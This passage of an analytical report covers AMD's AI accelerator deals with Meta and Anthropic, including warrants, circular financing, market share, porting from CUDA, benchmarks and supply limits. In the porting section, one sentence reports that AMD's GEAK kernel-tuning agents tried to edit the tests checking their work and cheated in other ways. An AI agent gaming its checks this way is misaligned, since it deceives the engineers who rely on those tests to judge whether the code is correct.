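AMD in turn committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Its quarterly filing lists new investment commitments of up to $5.0 billion, made after 27 June, which depend on certain contingencies and run through fiscal 2028. The filing does not name the recipient, but the amount and date match the Anthropic deal. The full $5 billion would cover about 1,670 racks, or about a fifth of the estimated $24 billion.

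### Which way the money flows

| | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order | 6 gigawatts, of which 1 is binding | 2 gigawatts, no binding minimum announced |
| Accelerator | Custom chip based on the MI450 | MI455X |
| What AMD provides | Up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each | Up to $5 billion in cash |
| What AMD gets in return, besides sales | $1.6 million at most | Shares in Anthropic |
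| Timing | After Meta's purchases | Through fiscal 2028, subject to contingencies |

The February agreement lets Meta become a shareholder in AMD, while the July agreement makes AMD a shareholder in Anthropic. The warrant could cost AMD's shareholders many times more than $5 billion, but only after Meta has bought the chips. Anthropic could receive some of AMD's money before it has paid for its racks, so the investment, unlike the warrant, can help fund the purchase. But AMD gets Anthropic shares for its $5 billion, and if it pays a fair price for them, it hasn't given Anthropic a discount.

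In October 2026, *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026) reported that AMD planned to invest $1 billion in a sale of Meta shares. The investment equals 1% to 2% of the estimated value of Meta's full 6-gigawatt order, too little to explain why Meta is buying AMD's chips. But it means each company may end up owning part of the other.

### The circular-financing dispute

Deals like these can be criticized as circular financing, in which a supplier gives money to a customer, the customer spends it on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports the spending as sales. If AMD invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends all of it on Helios racks, AMD gets its cash back as revenue. AMD has in effect exchanged racks for Anthropic shares, but its accounts show $5 billion of sales. Investors who see those sales as evidence of independent demand may pay too much for AMD's stock.

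For Meta, the worry is more about price than funding. The warrant can't pay for the first gigawatt, because Meta receives no shares until AMD has shipped it. But if AMD has to hand over shares to win an order, the cash price overstates what the customer was willing to pay. News of the order also raised AMD's share price, which made the warrant more valuable. Fortune reported that the shares rose more than 9% before the market opened on the day of the announcement, and the February news article put the rise at 14%. On a market value of $320 billion, that is a gain of $29 billion to $45 billion, about as much as all 160 million warrant shares were worth at the earlier price.

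The companies reply that the deals give both sides a reason to make the technology work. Su said in February that "Meta is taking a big bet on AMD" and that the warrant lets Meta share in the gains if AMD's shareholders do well. Hu argued that tying the warrant to performance gives both companies an interest in carrying out the deal and creating long-term value. Brown said Anthropic made its deal because it needs more computing power to keep Claude at the frontier and meet customer demand.

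Brown's argument is the strongest of these because it rests on demand from customers outside the loop. If Anthropic's customers pay enough for Claude to cover the cost of the racks, it matters little that AMD supplied some of the money at the start. About four-fifths of the estimated cost must come from sources other than AMD anyway. Anthropic also used AMD's chips before AMD announced the investment, and in November AMD could not make enough accelerators to meet demand. Su's argument about shared incentives is weaker because Meta can sell its AMD shares once it has exercised the warrant.

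A fall in demand for AI would affect AMD differently under the two deals. If Meta stopped buying after the first gigawatt, most of the warrant would probably lapse, sparing AMD's shareholders that dilution. If Anthropic cut its purchases, AMD could lose orders while its Anthropic shares fell in value and its guarantees to smaller cloud companies came due.

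## How far the deals reduce dependence on Nvidia

A developer depends on Nvidia if most of its computing power comes from Nvidia chips and it would struggle to move its work to other chips. In late 2026 AMD still supplies only a small share of AI computing power, although some developers can now switch inference to its chips quickly. Switching gives little security if AMD's chips run short whenever Nvidia's do, which is a risk because both companies' accelerators need the same manufacturer, packaging and memory.

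### AMD's share of AI computing power

Chip counts are a poor way to compare suppliers, because one MI455X does far more work than one MI300X. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks AI trends, uses "H100-equivalents" instead: a chip's peak speed at eight-bit arithmetic, divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives these figures for the last quarter of 2025:

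| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google (TPU) | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon (mainly Trainium) | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Nvidia shipped 13 times as much computing power as AMD, and Google's TPUs, which Google designs for its own data centres, supplied more than four times as much as AMD. These figures are rough. In most of Epoch AI's sales estimates, the top of the range is twice the bottom. Comparing computing power also leaves out memory, which is AMD's main advantage. But the gap is too large for these problems to explain.

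More recent figures show that Nvidia's data-centre revenue was more than 25 times AMD's accelerator revenue. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. AMD's was $8.5 billion for roughly the same period, including ordinary server processors. AMD expects its AI revenue to overtake its server-processor revenue only in the fourth quarter, according to Eastmoney, so accelerators brought in less than half of the total, or under $4.25 billion. Nvidia's figure also includes networking equipment and some processors.

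The gap should narrow a little in the fourth quarter. AMD forecasts revenue of $17 billion, which leaves $12.2 billion for data centres if its other businesses stay at $4.8 billion. More than half of that $12.2 billion would come from AI. Nvidia forecasts total revenue of $130 billion for its next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If data centres keep their share of Nvidia's revenue, they will bring in about $121 billion, just under 20 times AMD's AI revenue.

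AMD could supply about a tenth of new AI computing power in 2027. The 3 gigawatts of deployments that an analyst mentioned in November would take 700,000 to 900,000 accelerators. Shan and colleagues put the MI455X's peak performance at about ten times the H100's, so these accelerators would add 7 to 9 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continues, chip designers together will sell roughly 83 million H100-equivalents in 2027, and AMD's share would be 8% to 11%. This estimate assumes that AMD delivers on schedule and that few of the chips are Meta's smaller custom version.

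### Which chips developers already use

Some frontier developers had reduced their dependence on Nvidia before AMD's large deals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer used in December 2025, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes the chips the estimates are based on.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | Chips |
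|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mostly Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google as a whole owned about 75% TPUs and 25% Nvidia |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | About half Trainium2, the rest Nvidia and TPUs |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta as a whole owned about 80% Nvidia and 20% AMD |

Anthropic had already moved most of its computing from Nvidia chips to those of Amazon and Google, and AMD gives it a fourth supplier. OpenAI depended far more on Nvidia, so its agreement with AMD could reduce dependence on Nvidia more than Anthropic's does.

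Meta is the only one of the four for which AMD was already a large supplier, but the estimate that AMD supplies 20% of Meta's computing is uncertain. Epoch AI (2026) extrapolated it from 2024 estimates that attributed most Instinct sales to Meta and Microsoft. Much of Meta's computing goes to recommendation systems, and Epoch AI guesses that Meta's frontier lab gets about half of the total. The lab could therefore run entirely on Nvidia chips even if the 20% estimate is right.

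Meta's new AMD order may not reduce its dependence on Nvidia. According to Shan and colleagues, Meta's recommendation teams chose the smaller custom AMD chip before the company set up TBD Lab, its group for frontier language models. They report that TBD Lab has no interest in the custom chip and would much prefer Nvidia's Rubin, though they think AMD's standard MI455X could compete for the lab's work. Meta also announced a large Nvidia purchase days before its AMD deal, and SemiAnalysis has named Meta as a big customer for Google's TPUs.

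Custom chips are probably a bigger threat to Nvidia's share than AMD is. Broadcom, which helps Google develop TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That was twice as much as in the second quarter and nearly nine times what AMD shipped in late 2025. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms plan to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. AMD's agreements with the same two developers total at most 8 gigawatts. Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first custom accelerator. AMD benefits from that project too, because OpenAI chose AMD's EPYC processors to run alongside the new chips, according to Kovar.

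AMD's advantage over custom chips is that any company can buy AMD accelerators for its own data centres or rent them from several cloud providers. A developer that relies on Trainium, Amazon's custom chip, depends on Amazon instead of Nvidia.

### What has to change when a model moves from CUDA to ROCm

A model written in PyTorch needs few changes to run on AMD chips, so most of the rewriting is in its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic. CUDA kernels divide their work among groups of 32 threads, while AMD's accelerators up to the MI355X use groups of 64, so a kernel tuned for Nvidia has to arrange its work and data differently on those chips. The MI455X uses groups of 32, and Shan and colleagues describe one of its main mechanisms for moving data as almost identical to Nvidia's. That should make CUDA kernels easier to translate, but developers who tuned their software for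 the MI355X will have to redo much of that work for the MI455X.

Developers may also have to convert compressed models. A four-bit number has only 16 possible values, so each small block of weights needs a scale factor. Nvidia's NVFP4 format has one scale factor for every 16 weights. AMD's MI355X supports only a coarser four-bit format, MXFP4, with one for every 32. A developer with NVFP4 weights has to compress the model again for the MI355X and check that its answers are still as good. The MI455X can run NVFP4 directly.

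Large models also need software to move data between chips. Many developers process prompts on one group of accelerators and generate answers on another, which requires sending the key-value cache across a network. Open software for Nvidia chips has let developers split the work this way while also spreading a model's experts over many chips since early 2024, while the first public AMD version appeared in January 2026. AMD now has its own library for this traffic, MoRI, but five or six engineers do most of the work on it. In June 2026, Nvidia's maintainers also accepted AMD's code into NIXL, Nvidia's library for moving the cache.

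After porting its software to AMD chips, a developer has to test everything, because a faulty port can run fast and still give wrong answers. Until March 2026, one way of running DeepSeek-R1 across several AMD servers scored near zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while a simpler arrangement scored above 95%. AMD fixed that fault, and in June it patched another that produced fluent but wrong text. In July the model's score still fell from about 94% to 80% when it handled 64 requests at once, and AMD had declined to prioritise a fix.

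### Anthropic's weekend port

Shan and colleagues report that Tom Brown used Claude to get Anthropic's internal inference software running on AMD hardware over a weekend. Su gave a similar account in November, saying that a single engineer had got Anthropic's latest model running on MI355X racks in a weekend, with strong performance.

This is good evidence that CUDA protects Nvidia less than it used to. AI agents can now do much of the work of porting inference software, which once took a team of specialists. But Anthropic already ran Claude on three other kinds of chip, so its software was probably easier to adapt than that of a developer that had used only CUDA. Neither account compares the speed or cost with Nvidia's, and both companies had an interest in publicising the result. Anthropic will probably also have to redo some of the work for Helios.

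The port is weak evidence of how well AMD chips would handle training. During inference, a finished model only runs forwards. Training also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and thousands of chips have to stay in step for weeks or months. Small numerical errors can build up over that time. An engineer can compare a model's answers on AMD and Nvidia chips in minutes, but might notice a training fault only after weeks of wasted computing.

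This limits how much Nvidia capacity AMD could replace, judging by the port. OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on them. Morgan (2026) reports in *The Money AMD Is Chasing With Its Rackscale AI System Roadmaps* that Su expected inference to make up 60% of the accelerator market in 2026, up from 50% the year before. An accelerator good only for inference could still serve most of the market, but it couldn't take over most of Anthropic's 2025 computing work.

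Other developers can use AI agents in the same way. AMD's GEAK tool, which has agents write and tune kernels, made one model run about 22% faster on the MI355X. AMD had to stop the agents from editing the tests that checked their work and from cheating in other ways. Nvidia can use agents too, but Shan and colleagues expect agents to help AMD more because they reduce the value of Nvidia's larger engineering staff. However, the agents need accelerators to test their code on, and AMD's developers are short of them.

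### Benchmarks against Nvidia

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that measures how much text each accelerator can generate at a given response speed. In July 2026 Shan and colleagues reported that the MI355X, using AMD's own serving software, had caught up with Nvidia's B200 on MiniMax M3, a Chinese open model. On Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, under 30 days of software fixes had made the MI355X respond up to 18 times faster. Such a large gain shows that AMD can now improve its software quickly, but also that the MI355X ran the model badly at first.

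The results were weaker when a model ran across several servers. For DeepSeek-R1, separating prompt processing from answer generation gave two to three times the throughput of a single AMD server at the same response speed, but in many other AMD tests it helped only slightly or reduced performance.

The B200 is also no longer Nvidia's best product. Nvidia is shipping its newest system, the Vera Rubin rack, to CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer, so Azure and Oracle, two of AMD's largest cloud customers, are installing it as well.

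AMD claims its Helios rack produces up to 30% more tokens (pieces of text) per dollar than "the leading competitive solution", which a footnote identifies as Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. The comparison is for the model Kimi K2 Thinking, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. The 30% is a forecast based on AMD's estimates of both racks' throughput and its projections of their hourly prices.

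The chips' specifications make a moderate advantage plausible. By Shan and colleagues' figures, the MI455X can do 14% more eight-bit arithmetic at its peak than Rubin and has 6% more memory bandwidth, so most of a 30% gain would have to come from its larger memory or a lower price. If the two racks produced the same amount of text, Helios would have to cost 23% less per hour to reach that gain. For Meta and OpenAI, the value of their AMD warrants could easily outweigh a difference of that size.

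Independent tests of Helios have been slow to arrive. AMD had aimed to start nightly public tests of vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, on the MI455X by July, but the date slipped to October. Su said in November that early customers were seeing very strong performance, but she did not compare it with Vera Rubin's.

### The same factories and memory

AMD and Nvidia design their own accelerators, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the silicon for both, and for Google's and Amazon's chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for these advanced chips. TSMC also provides CoWoS, the packaging process that joins the silicon to its high-bandwidth memory. Analysts expected CoWoS capacity to grow from about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to about 100,000 at the end of 2026.

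All four designers also compete for high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make. Buyers spent about $35 billion on it in 2025, roughly twice as much as in 2024. Each MI455X uses 12 stacks, compared with eight for each Rubin, so 1,000 stacks could supply 83 MI455Xs or 125 Rubins. The Rubins would have about 31% more peak arithmetic in total, although both groups would hold the same amount of data. If memory limits chip production, giving AMD a larger share of a fixed supply could therefore reduce the world's total AI computing power, at least as measured in H100-equivalents.

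AMD's and Nvidia's supply needs overlap only partly. AMD makes the MI455X's main compute dies on TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process, while competing accelerators use 3-nanometre ones. Nvidia's Rubin uses memory that runs about 40% faster per connection than the MI455X's, so memory makers may be able to sell AMD stacks that are too slow for Nvidia. AMD could therefore make more accelerators without competing with Nvidia for these parts, though it would still need packaging capacity.

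Supply already affects what AMD can sell. When AMD raised its 2027 forecast in November, Su said customers had expanded their plans and the company had secured more supply to meet them. Shan and colleagues believe memory shortages also made AMD drop a planned extra tier of slower memory from each MI455X.

Nvidia is in a stronger position than AMD to reserve scarce parts. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. That increase is more than three times the $30.3 billion of unconditional commitments AMD had at the end of June, some of which were for cloud rental and software. The totals cover different things, but they suggest that AMD will struggle to outbid Nvidia for parts.

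### Prices and bargaining power

A second supplier can help buyers even if it adds few chips to the world's total. If a developer can credibly threaten to buy from AMD, Nvidia has a reason to offer a lower price, earlier delivery or other favourable terms. SemiAnalysis made this argument about Google's TPUs, writing that buyers gain from adopting them "even before turning one on".

Nvidia has plenty of room to cut prices. Its gross margin was about 75% in the third quarter, so products it sold for $100 cost about $25 to make. If competition from AMD forced Nvidia to sell them for $90, customers would save $10 and Nvidia would still make a gross profit of about $65. The lower price would not increase TSMC's supply of wafers or memory makers' supply of stacks, so in the short run it would move money from Nvidia to its customers without adding computing power.

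There is little sign so far in Nvidia's results that AMD has given buyers more bargaining power. Nvidia's gross margin was slightly higher than a year earlier, when AMD offered no rack-scale system. Nvidia expects the margin to fall to 71% or 72% next quarter, but rising component costs could explain that as easily as competition. Nvidia has little need to offer discounts while customers want more chips than it can make, and if a developer left, Nvidia might just sell the chips to someone else. AMD should give buyers more bargaining power once supply catches up with demand.

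Having more suppliers also complicates policies that control AI by regulating chip sales. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI says it probably meant to sell to Chinese customers once it could export them. Nvidia's latest forecast still assumes no revenue from data-centre accelerators in China. A rule that applied only to Nvidia would leave buyers free to turn to AMD, which lists export rules among the risks to its own business. Regulators could cover all the major American designers by regulating TSMC, which makes their chips, but they would still miss the chips China makes itself.
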